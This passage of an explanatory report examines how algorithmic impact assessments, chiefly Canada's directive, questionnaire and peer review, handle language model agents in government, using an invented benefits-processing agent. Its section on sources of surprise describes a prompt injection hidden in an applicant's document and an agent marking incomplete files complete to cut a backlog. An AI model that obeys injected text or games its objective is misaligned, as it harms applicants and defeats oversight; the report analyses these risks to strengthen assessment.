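# Algorithmic impact assessment of language model agents in government

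## What algorithmic impact assessments are and how agents differ from scoring models

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of how an automated system may affect people and what safeguards it needs. A public agency conducts the assessment before it starts using the system and revisits it while the system is running. The assessment covers automated decision systems, which are any technologies that assist or replace the judgment of a human decision-maker. It mostly concerns administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a disability benefit or refusing a visa.

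Governments began to require these assessments in 2019, mostly with models in mind that turn the facts of a case into a score. They are now starting to adopt language model agents, which are text-producing AI models connected to other software so that they can look things up, change records and send messages. It is unclear whether requirements designed for scoring models are adequate for software that can take these actions.

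### Where the assessments came from

The best-known early proposal is *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), published that April by the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. It takes US environmental law as its model. Federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before they go ahead with a project such as a highway, and the public can read the statement and object. Reisman and colleagues conceded that this process had not stopped environmental damage. In Corpus Christi, Texas, for example, the assessment for a highway overlooked that construction would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. But they valued the process because it had made officials more alert to environmental harm and had given outsiders a way to engage with technical questions.

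Their own procedure has five stages. The first is a review before acquisition, while officials and the public can still refuse the system. This review applies however the agency gets the software, including as a gift. The data company Palantir, for example, gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. The second stage is disclosure. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, describes each system it has or wants, assesses each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and explains how outside researchers will get access once it is running. The third stage is a period of public comment. The fourth is a period for legal challenge, when people can go to an oversight body or a court if the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly. Finally, the agency renews the assessment on a schedule, such as every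 two years, with only a light update if nothing significant has changed.

Reisman and colleagues considered publication and outside access the new parts of algorithmic impact assessments. Organisations also use data protection impact assessments under European privacy law to identify risks in advance, but they do not have to publish them or give outside researchers access.

The proposal also suits models that measure people better than it suits agents. The sample definition Reisman and colleagues offered an education agency covered "systems, tools, or statistical models used to measure or evaluate" a teacher's performance. They also expected that for many systems researchers would need only the inputs, the outputs and some simple information about the algorithm. But an agent that fetches a file, writes to an applicant and updates a record has taken several consequential actions before it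 produces anything people would normally call its output.

Canada made assessment mandatory for its federal departments in 2019, through a directive whose questionnaire assigns each system one of four impact levels. The New Zealand Government's voluntary *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, released in July 2020, lists 29 signatories, including the police and the tax department. Their six commitments cover transparency, partnership with Māori, engagement with the people affected, data quality, privacy and human rights (including regular peer review of algorithms), and human oversight. The charter does not give a technical definition of an algorithm, on the reasoning that a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one.

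That choice brings agents within the charter without any amendment, but it also made the charter harder to apply. The independent review behind the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* found that many agencies struggled to work out what they should count. Stats NZ, the national statistics office, has since supplied a screening test. Under its *Algorithm impact assessment user guide*, an agency first asks whether the algorithm is likely to have a "material impact" on people's rights, opportunities or access to services, and completes a full questionnaire and report only if the answer is yes or unsure. A score that helps to determine eligibility for benefits needs the full assessment, while a chatbot that helps an official write an email does not. Software that digitises handwriting for an archive doesn't need one either, but the same software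 may need one if it reads application forms, because people whose handwriting it misreads could be denied the service. The test therefore depends on the algorithm's purpose, which is easy to state for a tool with one job. Agencies remain free to adopt the documents in whole or in part.

### A model that returns a score

A scoring model turns a fixed set of inputs into one number or class. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, takes data about a family and returns a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight learned from past child welfare cases, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

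An assessor can check this kind of model in detail. Experts can read the weights to see which facts raise a score. They can also run thousands of old cases through the model and compare the scores of different groups. The same family data produces the same score each time, and the score is always one of twenty numbers. It has no effect until a person acts on it or someone builds a second program that does.

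Scoring models can still be unsafe. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, to what was probably a risk-scoring model. Many scoring models, including neural networks, are also much harder to interpret than Allegheny's. But even those typically return a number or a yes or no, so an assessor knows the range of possible outputs in advance and can ask what the agency will do with each one.

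### An agent that acts

Rystrøm and colleagues sort government AI into five classes. In hand-coded systems, people write the rules. Glass-box systems, such as Allegheny's, derive rules from data that experts can still inspect. Black-box systems also derive their rules from data, but experts cannot inspect them. General-purpose systems, mainly large language models, learn from broad data and then serve many different tasks. The fifth class, agentic systems, can pursue complex and general goals, act autonomously and affect their environment. In practice, such an agent is a language model, connected to software tools, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. Each time it uses an outside program to read a file, send a letter or change a record, it makes a tool call.

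The example used throughout is an invented system called the benefits agent. It follows a workflow that the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives as a plausible use: reviewing incoming applications, checking them against eligibility rules, retrieving files from internal systems, and summarising them or making a recommendation for a human decision-maker. The benefits agent also drafts the letter to the applicant. It handles 1,000 applications a day and makes 40 tool calls on each, for a total of 40,000 calls a day. Of the 40 calls on each application, 37 only read or compute something. The other three have an effect outside the agent: they update the status of the case, save the recommendation to the record, and email the applicant about any missing document. The agent therefore makes 3,000 calls a day that change a record or send something.

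Rystrøm and colleagues take their definition from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which describes agents along four dimensions and proposes grades for each. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. It ranges from a system that can only do as its operator dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. The benefits agent sits in the middle, at the grade where a system does most tasks alone but needs human input for critical determinations. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal that the system can pursue directly to goals that it sets for itself. The benefits agent is somewhere in the middle because it breaks "process this application" into smaller goals and works through them. Generality is the breadth of tasks and domains a system can handle. The benefits agent's job is narrow, though the language model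 inside it can also do unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday.

The remaining dimension, efficacy, is an agent's ability to affect the world, and it fits government agents less neatly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by combining the strength of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in: simulated, physical, or "mediated", where it can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries. Taken literally, none of these categories covers an agent that changes a payment record, because its tool call can cause a missed payment without a human intermediary or any physical movement. This is probably the most important case for government work.

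Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and where it operates. An agency that gives the benefits agent permission to approve payments has created a different system, even if the model is unchanged. An assessment therefore has to describe the model, its tools and its permissions together, and it goes out of date when any of them changes.

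Some arithmetic shows how far this is from a score between 1 and 20. Suppose an agent has 12 tools and takes 10 steps, and at each step it can call any of the tools. The number of possible sequences is 12 multiplied by itself ten times:

12^10 = 61,917,364,224, or about 62 billion.

A team that ran 10,000 trial cases, each following a different path, would have seen about one in every six million possible sequences. The benefits agent takes 40 steps for each application, so with the same 12 tools, the number of possible sequences has 44 digits.

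Nearly all of these sequences are nonsense that a competent agent should never produce, such as sending the same letter ten times in a row. An agency can also shrink the number by taking tools away. With 4 tools instead of 12, ten steps allow about a million sequences, a reduction by a factor of 59,049. But the count also understates the possibilities, because it treats every call to the email tool as identical, whoever receives the message and whatever it says. The agent may well be steady in ordinary use, but nobody can list in advance everything it might do and check each item, as one can with twenty scores. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reproduce, reflects this by describing agentic systems as taking actions towards goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

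Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that somebody has to monitor an agent as it runs and be able to interrupt it, whereas a person can review each score, or even each chatbot answer, after the fact. The argument is persuasive, but so far it rests more on reasoning about the technology than on observation of government offices. Rystrøm and colleagues coded 91 widely cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025 and found none that studied an agent in use. Their method may explain part of this gap, since new work has had little time to gather citations.

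### Four sources of surprise

If the benefits agent marks an application as complete when the proof of income is missing, the error could have at least four causes, which require different remedies.

The agent may simply have mistaken a letter from the applicant's bank for a payslip. Language models can make such mistakes in fluent, plausible prose. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Rystrøm and colleagues use as a cautionary case, told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. In an agent, errors also accumulate over the steps. If each of the 40 tool calls succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, all 40 succeed in about 96 per cent of applications, which leaves about 39 applications a day with at least one faulty step. At 99 per cent per call, the figure is about 330. Both success rates are assumptions, but they show why testing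 single steps can make the whole process seem more reliable than it is.

The cause may also be variation between runs. A language model commonly produces text by drawing each next word from a range of likely ones, so the agent can handle the same application differently a second time. On most runs it would have opened the income folder and found it empty, but on this run it began with the housing folder, found a document that looked sufficient, and stopped there. Because each applicant gets only one run, two people in identical circumstances may be treated differently for no reason that anyone could defend to them. Testing each file once will not reveal this problem, so testers have to run the same file many times and measure how much the results vary.

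A third possibility is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads in order to change what it does. The applicant has uploaded a document containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any software that reads it to mark the file complete. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the applicant's document as the same kind of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction instead of the operator's. A lie on a form can only change a scoring model's score, whereas an injected instruction can set off any action for which the agent has a tool. Old case files are a poor test for prompt injection because nobody wrote them with an agent in mind. In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies published guidance on agents, for governments among others, and recommended tests in which people deliberately attack the system, as Digital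 Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) records.

The last explanation is misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues something other than what its operators intended. Suppose the agency tells the agent to keep the backlog down, and the agent marks doubtful files complete because that is faster than writing to applicants and waiting for answers. It has read the documents correctly, it does the same on every run, and no outsider has interfered. The Government of Canada warns departments about this kind of behaviour, saying that an agent may optimise for the wrong objective or take shortcuts even when its instructions seem clear.

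In the case record, all four appear as a file marked complete with a document missing. Better document reading would fix the problem with the bank letter but not the one with the backlog. Repeated runs would expose the variation, but an agent that takes the same improper shortcut every time would look perfectly consistent. Scoring models also make errors, and they can reward the wrong thing if their designers train them on the wrong target, but a statistician can look for these faults as patterns in the scores. An agent's fault may lie in the order of its steps, in a file it never opened, or in a message it sent along the way.

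### How far governments have gone

Governments are at an early stage in using agents, but their ambitions are considerable. In September 2026, officials from several countries announced a working group under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly wealthy democracies. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from tools that answer questions to systems that act. The group's members come from different legal traditions and do not expect agents to develop in the same way in each country, but they agree that capabilities are advancing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

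The United Arab Emirates has set the most aggressive target of the governments discussed here. In August 2026, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop for a national project that aims to convert half of government operations, services and tasks to agents within two years, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October, The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reported that a Dubai programme would assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies. A federal platform called FedAI followed on 25 November, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), and within days the government had enlisted 17 partners for the effort, Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* (2026). The 50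 per cent target is little guide to how many agents are at work today or whether any of them is involved in decisions about people's rights. But if the Emirates even partly meet it in two years, agents will have spread through a government within a single renewal cycle of the kind Reisman and colleagues suggested in 2018.

Estonia has moved more gradually. Its government assistant, Bürokratt, began as a hand-coded chatbot, and Rystrøm and colleagues describe an upgrade that lets a language model query the state's databases to handle complicated requests. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate different agencies' agents. In June 2026 the Estonian government announced that it would create digital identities for AI agents so that it could track their decisions. Aldane reported in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* that this was thought to be a world first.

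## Canada's risk questionnaire applied to an agent

Canada has the most developed compulsory assessment regime, and its government publishes the scoring formula, so anyone can apply it to the benefits agent. A department fills in a questionnaire, the formula turns the answers into an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact), and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide. If the formula puts the benefits agent at Level II when it belongs at Level III, the department can meet all its requirements and still provide too few safeguards.

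### The directive and its amendments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that writes administrative policy for federal departments, sets the rules in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive is a binding instruction to officials, not an act of Parliament. It took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The possible consequences of ignoring it range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked at the Secretariat, reported in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that it had not yet disciplined anyone under the directive.

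The Secretariat has reviewed the directive four times, at first on a planned six-month cycle and now every two years. The first review tightened the rules on transparency and quality, and the second produced guidance. The third led to amendments in April 2023, which extended the directive beyond services for the public to decisions about federal employees and required departments to test the model for bias as well as the data. The fourth began in 2024 and covered seven topics, including human rights, people with disabilities, banned uses and a new definition of AI, but none was about systems that act on their own. The Secretariat proposed adopting the OECD's definition, under which AI systems differ in their "levels of autonomy" and can influence "physical or virtual environments". But the questionnaire that came out of the same review has no question that measures autonomy.

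The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page gave late spring 2025 as the date for publishing the amended directive. Clause numbers show that the version now in force differs from both the 2023 text and the consultation draft in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The duty to consult lawyers, for example, is subsection 6.3.10 in both of those documents but 6.3.12 in the directive that the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page cited in May 2026. Some details may have changed, but the 2023 text is still good evidence of how the duties rise from level to level, because the 2026 page confirms that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still increase at higher levels.

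### Which of the agent's tasks count

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies when a federal department uses a system in production that contributes to an administrative decision and replaces or assists human judgment. The department must also have developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, or significantly modified it since then. About 97 institutions qualify as departments, but the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, does not.

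Production includes pilots. The benefits agent is in scope if it processes fifty real applications as a trial, because its output contributes to decisions about fifty people, but not if it runs on sample files in a test environment. Unlike a scoring model, an agent can blur this boundary. If a developer leaves the email tool connected during testing, the agent can write to real applicants even though nobody uses its recommendations. The Government counts a system as in production when it is in use and has "impacts on real clients", so this test would probably qualify, but the department would find out only after the agent had sent the emails.

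The directive covers the agent's main work, even though an officer makes the final decision. The Government's list of covered activities includes summarising client information so that officers can determine eligibility, presenting an officer with information from several sources, and reviewing benefit applications to recommend approval or denial. Its list of excluded activities includes checking that an applicant has filled in all mandatory fields before a form moves on, sending an email to an inbox when defined keywords appear, and calculating costs from published prices. A program that applies a criterion stated outright in the regulations, such as a minimum age of 18, is also excluded.

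The benefits agent does its own versions of those clerical jobs, and the list is harder to apply to them. A program that checks whether the income field is blank exercises no judgment. The agent checks whether the applicant has supplied proof of income, so it has to decide whether a letter from a bank is good enough. A manager might call both jobs a completeness check, but the agent's version is in scope under the general test, which is whether the system assists or replaces "human judgment, discretion or critical thought". The agent's email about a missing document is also in scope, because the agent sends it based on its reading of the file, not on a keyword.

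The boundary between covered and uncovered tasks hardly matters for a single agent, because the directive applies to systems and one covered task brings in everything the system does. It matters more when a department divides the work among several agents. Suppose one agent checks whether applications are complete, another gathers records, and a third recommends decisions. The directive plainly covers the recommendation agent. It also covers the records agent, since providing information to an officer counts as partial automation. But the department could sincerely describe the completeness agent as clerical and never assess it, even though an applicant whose file it wrongly marks as incomplete may wait months for a benefit.

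Apart from that gap, the scope test works well for agents. It depends on how a system affects human judgment, and the Government states that it covers generative AI as well as everything from simple rules to neural networks. The directive therefore covers the benefits agent without amendment.

### From answers to a level

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and it publishes the second version. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures that reduce the risk. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 and 34. The form adds up points as the department answers, and an online results page shows the impact level and the reasons for it.

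The table shows the maximum score for each area. The last column contains invented scores for the benefits agent, chosen to show how the formula works near a boundary.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
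| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The formula takes 15 per cent off the raw score only if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points. It then expresses the score as a percentage of 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 per cent is Level II, 51 to 75 per cent is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

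For the benefits agent, the calculation without the deduction is:

95 ÷ 169 = 56 per cent, which is Level III.

The mitigation score is 62 out of 77, or 80.5 per cent, so the deduction applies:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75

80.75 ÷ 169 = 48 per cent, which is Level II.

Under the 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at Level III, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the system before launch. At Level II, the system can decide without direct human involvement, and the directive requires no special approval. Any raw score from 86 to 99 would drop from Level III to Level II in the same way.

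The cut-off is abrupt. With 61 mitigation points the agent stays at Level III, and the 62nd point takes 14.25 points off its score. Rewarding good practice is reasonable, and 80 per cent is a fairly demanding standard, but the points have little to do with what makes an agent risky. The mitigation questions concern consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A few would help with an agent, such as whether the department logs changes to the model and monitors its performance over time. None covers restrictions on the agent's tools. The closest is whether information stays in a "closed system" with no connection to any other, and the benefits agent fails that by design. It can still get the deduction, because a department can lose 15 of the 77 points and qualify. The department could even skip consultation, which is worth only 10 points.

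The Secretariat states on its page that implementing the required measures "does not alter the impact level", which seems to contradict the formula. The two are compatible if the statement refers to safeguards that a department adopts because of its assigned level. Those safeguards do not affect the level until the department completes a new assessment, whereas mitigation reported in the questionnaire counts immediately. At the design stage, this includes mitigation that the department only intends to carry out, since many of the questions begin "Will you". The second round, before launch, is supposed to check that the department did what it intended.

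The deduction could also let the department remove the officer later without raising the system's impact level. The benefits agent only makes recommendations, so the department would describe it as partial automation. If the department then let the agent decide applications itself, it would have to complete a new assessment and change that answer to full automation. The system would stay at Level II as long as the change added no more than four points to the raw score of 95.

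### How far the technology can move the score

The two areas that describe the technology itself, system and algorithm, are worth 17 and 15 points, or 19 per cent of the 169 available. Each level is about 25 percentage points wide, so a system that scored only in these areas could not get past Level I. Any real system would also score elsewhere. But even if a department replaced the simplest possible system with the most worrying one, the project could rise by one level at most, provided every answer outside these two areas stayed the same.

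It could well rise by that one level. In the table, the benefits agent has 20 points in the two areas. A simple scoring model that did the same job but had only 8 points would bring the raw score to 83, or 49 per cent, which would put the project at Level II before any deduction. An agent with all 32 points would bring the raw score to 107, or 63 per cent, which is still Level III.

The largest area is data, with 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact on people. This weighting suits a scoring model, which learns from past cases and can only score new ones. It suits an agent less well, because much of the danger comes from what the agent can do after it has read the data. However, some features of agents earn points under data and impact, so the 32 points do not fully measure how much technology counts. The data area includes questions on whether a system draws on several sources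 and analyses unstructured material such as text files. The impact area includes one on whether the system makes assessments that require judgment or discretion. For the benefits agent, the answer to all of these would be yes.

The questionnaire has no questions about the agent's powers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the full set of questions from the fourth review. None of them covers which tools a system can call, whether it can change records or only read them, or how many steps it can take before a person looks at its work.

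A few questions come close to covering an agent's actions and access. The department ticks the capabilities that apply to its system, and the options include "workflow automation" and a kind of risk assessment that can "trigger specific actions". The department would tick the first for the benefits agent, but it would also tick it for a program that only forwards forms between inboxes. Another question covers granting, monitoring and revoking "access permission to the system". Most readers would take this to mean which staff can log in, not which other systems the agent can enter, which is probably more important for security.

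Another question is whether the system will interface with other IT systems. The answer can only be yes or no, so a model that reads one database gets the same result as an agent that can alter payment records. Prompt injection fits best under another yes-or-no question, in the project area, about whether malicious actors might target the system, for instance to commit fraud. A department that had never heard of prompt injection could answer it with ordinary fraud in mind.

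The questions about the model are dated. A department has to state whether its model is "discriminative" or "generative", and the examples of generative models are linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes. Both are statistical methods for sorting cases into classes. They are technically generative because they model how the data in each class arise, but they are decades older than language models and cannot write a sentence. An official who relied on these examples could easily misclassify a language model.

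The questionnaire also has no question about how often the system makes mistakes or how much its results vary when it processes the same file twice. A version of the benefits agent that gets one tool call in a hundred wrong would score the same as one that gets one in a thousand wrong. The score takes into account the proportion of clients to whom the department applies the system, but not the number of applicants.

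### Unknown answers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, so unknown answers count as low risk.

This can change the level without any mitigation. If the department could not answer questions that would have added 11 points, the benefits agent's raw score would fall from 95 to 84, which is 49.7 per cent, or Level II. The 16 data questions have an average maximum of 3.4 points, so leaving four of them unanswered could be enough.

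A department is likely to be unable to answer some questions in the data area for an agent that runs on a commercial language model. These include who collected the training data, whether the data represent the department's clients, and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. A department can find this out for a scoring model it trained on its own case files, but for a commercial language model it usually has to rely on what the vendor discloses. For the questions on representativeness and bias, it can at least select "unsure" and explain why, so that readers of the published assessment will see what it doesn't know.

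The Secretariat may have had a practical reason for this rule. At the start of a project, a team has not yet settled many of the details, and if every unknown took the highest score, a harmless project could start at Level IV. The team is supposed to fill in the gaps when it completes the form again before launch. That works for details the team will decide itself, such as who will have access, but not for facts that only the vendor knows and may never release. For these, the highest score would be a better default before launch, because it would give the department a reason to press the vendor for an answer.

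The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that only projects at Level II or above need a peer reviewer. A reviewer could notice that too many unknown answers had lowered a project's score, but nobody would have to check a project whose unknown answers had put it at Level I.

### One decision and many actions

A department can name more than one administrative decision in the section about the decision, but it answers each of the seven questions in the impact section only once, about the effects of "the decision". It states whether the effects are reversible and how long they could last, then grades the effects on people's rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the environment.

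One answer per question is enough for a model whose score feeds into a decision. The benefits agent takes three actions with outside effects on each application, and some are easier to undo than others. An official who notices a wrong case status can correct it in a minute, and an officer who disagrees with the saved recommendation can ignore it, but nobody can unsend an email. If the agent writes to an old address that the applicant's former partner now uses, and lists the medical documents missing from the file, the breach of privacy is permanent.

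But the department would probably base its answers on the decision to grant or refuse the benefit. An applicant can challenge a refusal, so the department might reasonably choose "likely reversible". That answer fits the refusal but overlooks the agent's least reversible action. A careful team might base its answers on the worst action instead, but the wording of the questions does not require that, so two departments with identical agents could arrive at different impact levels.

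The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), an earlier draft of the questions, included a question on whether the stakes of "the decisions" were very high. The question was blunt, but the plural might at least have prompted a department to consider more than the final outcome. The 2025 set does not include it.

### When a change requires a new assessment

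Departments must review and update an assessment on a schedule they choose, and also when the system's functionality or scope changes. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that process a high volume of cases, affect many clients, operate in a fast-changing environment or have reached Level III or IV.

The Government of Canada lists examples of significant and insignificant changes to settle when a system from before April 2020 comes under the directive. The lists are also a useful guide for agents, because the government requires a new and updated assessment when a department significantly modifies a newer system. Significant changes include upgrading the system's "analytical capabilities or functioning", serving a different population, and using the system to deliver another service. Insignificant changes include regular maintenance, security patches, moving to different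 servers, and retraining that does not significantly affect what the model can do.

Suppose the vendor replaces the language model inside the benefits agent with a newer version. If the vendor advertises better reasoning, the agent's analytical capabilities have improved and the department needs a new assessment, but if the vendor calls the change a minor update with some security fixes, it looks like maintenance. The department can't tell from either description whether the agent now accepts a bank letter as proof of income when it used to reject one. To learn whether it needs a new assessment, the department would have to run a set of old files through both versions, several times each, and compare the results, which is already a large part of the work of an assessment.

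A department with its own scoring model usually knows when the model changes, because only its staff can change it. A department that rents a model may not know. Two of the mitigation questions are whether the department keeps an up-to-date log of changes to the model and whether its audit trail identifies the exact version behind each decision. A department that rents its model can honestly answer yes only if the vendor announces every change. The 2024 draft also had a question about maintenance agreements with outside suppliers, which would have been a good place to address this dependence on the vendor, but the Secretariat left it out of the 2025 set.

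The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set a stricter rule in the 2023 text of the directive, which requires departments to obtain and keep all released versions of proprietary software components. Departments can do this for programs that run on their own computers, but vendors of the leading commercial language models generally sell access to a model without providing a copy. To comply, a department would need an unusual contract or a model whose weights it could download.

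The need for an update is clearer when a department adds a tool. Suppose it gives the benefits agent, which could previously only write emails, a tool that releases a payment once an officer has approved the application. This changes the system's functionality, so the department has to update the assessment. But when its staff go through the questionnaire again, they may find that none of the scored answers has changed. The agent already interfaced with other IT systems and automated a workflow, and it still only supports an officer's decision. The staff would describe the new tool in the text boxes, where the public could read about it, but the score and the level could stay the same even though the agent can now pay out money.

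A change to the agent's written instructions is even easier to overlook. If a manager adds a line telling the agent to keep the backlog down, the model, tools, clients and service stay the same. The Government gives no example like this, and many departments would probably treat the change as routine maintenance. But the instruction could lead the agent to mark doubtful files as complete, which would affect more people than most software upgrades do. The general rule covers changes in functionality "that could impact the decision", so departments should apply it to instructions as well.

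### The case for ignoring the technology

The low weight on technology is deliberate. Bitar and colleagues explain in a footnote that the government intended to regulate the automation of a type of decision "regardless of the choice of technology". Their paper was a staff report for a consultation, not an official position, but the questionnaire's structure supports their account.

A good argument for this approach is that wrongly losing a disability benefit does the same harm whether the error came from a spreadsheet or from advanced AI. The model behind the Dutch benefits scandal probably only scored risks, so a regime that reserved its strictest duties for advanced AI might not have applied them to it. Rules that name particular technologies also go out of date, as the question that mentions naive Bayes shows. The scope test has lasted better because it doesn't make any particular technology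 a condition.

Departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision, even at the lowest level. A department can correct a wrong level by completing a new assessment.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has shown some doubt about leaving technology out. Its proposed changes for the fourth review listed "the type of technology being used" among the factors that could make a system's context more or less risky. The 2026 page lists context and data as influences on the level, but does not mention technology by name.

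The argument for neutrality is strongest when a system has the same consequences as the decision it supports, as with a scoring model that an officer consults. The benefits agent also sends emails, and the worst of them can do harm that no benefit decision involves. The questionnaire's narrow definition of consequences is therefore a bigger problem than the principle of sorting systems by their consequences.

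The department could remedy this and keep the principle intact by answering the seven impact questions separately for each action that has an effect outside the agent, and counting the worst answers. The benefits agent would need 21 answers instead of seven, and the new payment tool would add another seven. The same method would apply to an older program that sends letters automatically, so the assessment would remain just as neutral about technology. This would be laborious for an agent with dozens of tools, and the department would have to group similar ones. But the impact level would then depend on what the agent can do, and it could rise when someone extends the agent's powers.

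This would still not capture how likely the agent is to go wrong. The Canadian design leaves that to testing and monitoring. This separation makes sense for a scoring model because a statistician can estimate its error rate from old cases before launch. It is riskier for an agent because the tests have to cover hidden instructions, variation between runs and shortcuts that look like good performance. A department that starts at too low an impact level may have no outside expert to point out what its tests missed.

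## Canada's peer review before launch

Peer review is the main chance for an outsider to tell a department that it has put its system at the wrong impact level. At least one expert must review any system at Level II or above before it handles real cases, and the department must publish the review or a summary. The 2023 amendments introduced both the deadline and the publication requirement. Bitar and colleagues had pointed out that the earlier rules set no deadline for the review and let departments keep it private.

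The Government of Canada explains the procedure in a January 2025 guide, which builds on a 2020 report by Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar of the University of Ottawa. In the university's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, Millar recalls that they found no other country doing this kind of peer review, so they looked at privacy assessments, environmental assessments and research ethics. Reviewers in those fields mostly read documents. For example, an ethics board reads the plan for an experiment but doesn't run it, and a Canadian peer reviewer can work the same way.

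### Choosing the reviewer

Levels II and III require at least one expert. Level IV requires at least two experts and at least two independent reports. The benefits agent therefore needs only one reviewer, whether it is rated Level II or Level III. The Government strongly recommends more than one at every level, because the review requires both technical knowledge, such as machine learning or statistics, and knowledge of ethics, privacy or public policy.

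A reviewer must be able to get a security clearance and normally needs five years of relevant work experience, although the department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. Someone who has spent five years testing datasets for bias would qualify to review the benefits agent without ever having tested an agent. This is hard to avoid for now, since few people have worked with language model agents for five years.

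Reviewers can come from any level of government, a university, a civil society group, a vendor or an advisory board that the Treasury Board Secretariat specifies. The department chooses them and vets them for conflicts of interest. Reviewers have to disclose past work on the system, ties to the department and payment for the review. Payment is allowed, but the Government prefers that it go to the reviewer's institution. It also recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. If a conflict can't be mitigated, the reviewer has to withdraw.

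### What the reviewer checks

The Government suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It takes place once there is a system to assess, while there is still time to fix what the reviewer finds. The department supplies the completed questionnaire and many supporting documents, including the source code, the system's architecture, the origin of the data, the results of bias tests and information about audit trails. If the department bought the system, it has to get the documents from the vendor.

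The reviewer starts by comparing the questionnaire with the documents. If the answers need correcting, the reviewer should go no further until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. This is the most valuable step for the benefits agent, which would go back up to Level III if the reviewer found a single undeserved mitigation point.

The reviewer then works through the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, which has 49 questions in ten areas. Nine concern fairness, including whether the bias testing is sufficient and whether the department will be able to explain a decision to the client. Only three concern security: whether the department has completed a security assessment, has authority to operate the system, and has a process for handling incidents.

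None of the 49 questions is about an agent's tools or permissions, attacks through the documents it reads, or logs of complete runs. One question asks whether the department has "adequately stress tested" the system, but the example given is coping with large volumes of requests. The benefits agent could pass by processing many applications on time, even if it followed every instruction hidden in them.

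Reviewers do not have to run the system. The Government of Canada tells them to assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and to have access to the model "where possible". A reviewer can ask to test the agent, but reading the documents is enough. This is a lenient interpretation of the directive, an older text in which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires experts "to review the automated decision system", which could easily mean testing it.

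In the final report, the reviewer names the model version, confirms or questions the impact level, and separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The project lead responds to each recommendation with a commitment or reasons for rejecting it. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program considers the report and the response before launch, but the reviewer has no veto. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full publication, the department can publish a plain-language summary written in consultation with the reviewer. Reviews of commercial language models will probably often be published only as summaries, because vendors closely guard the details of their models.

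### Reviews of three immigration systems

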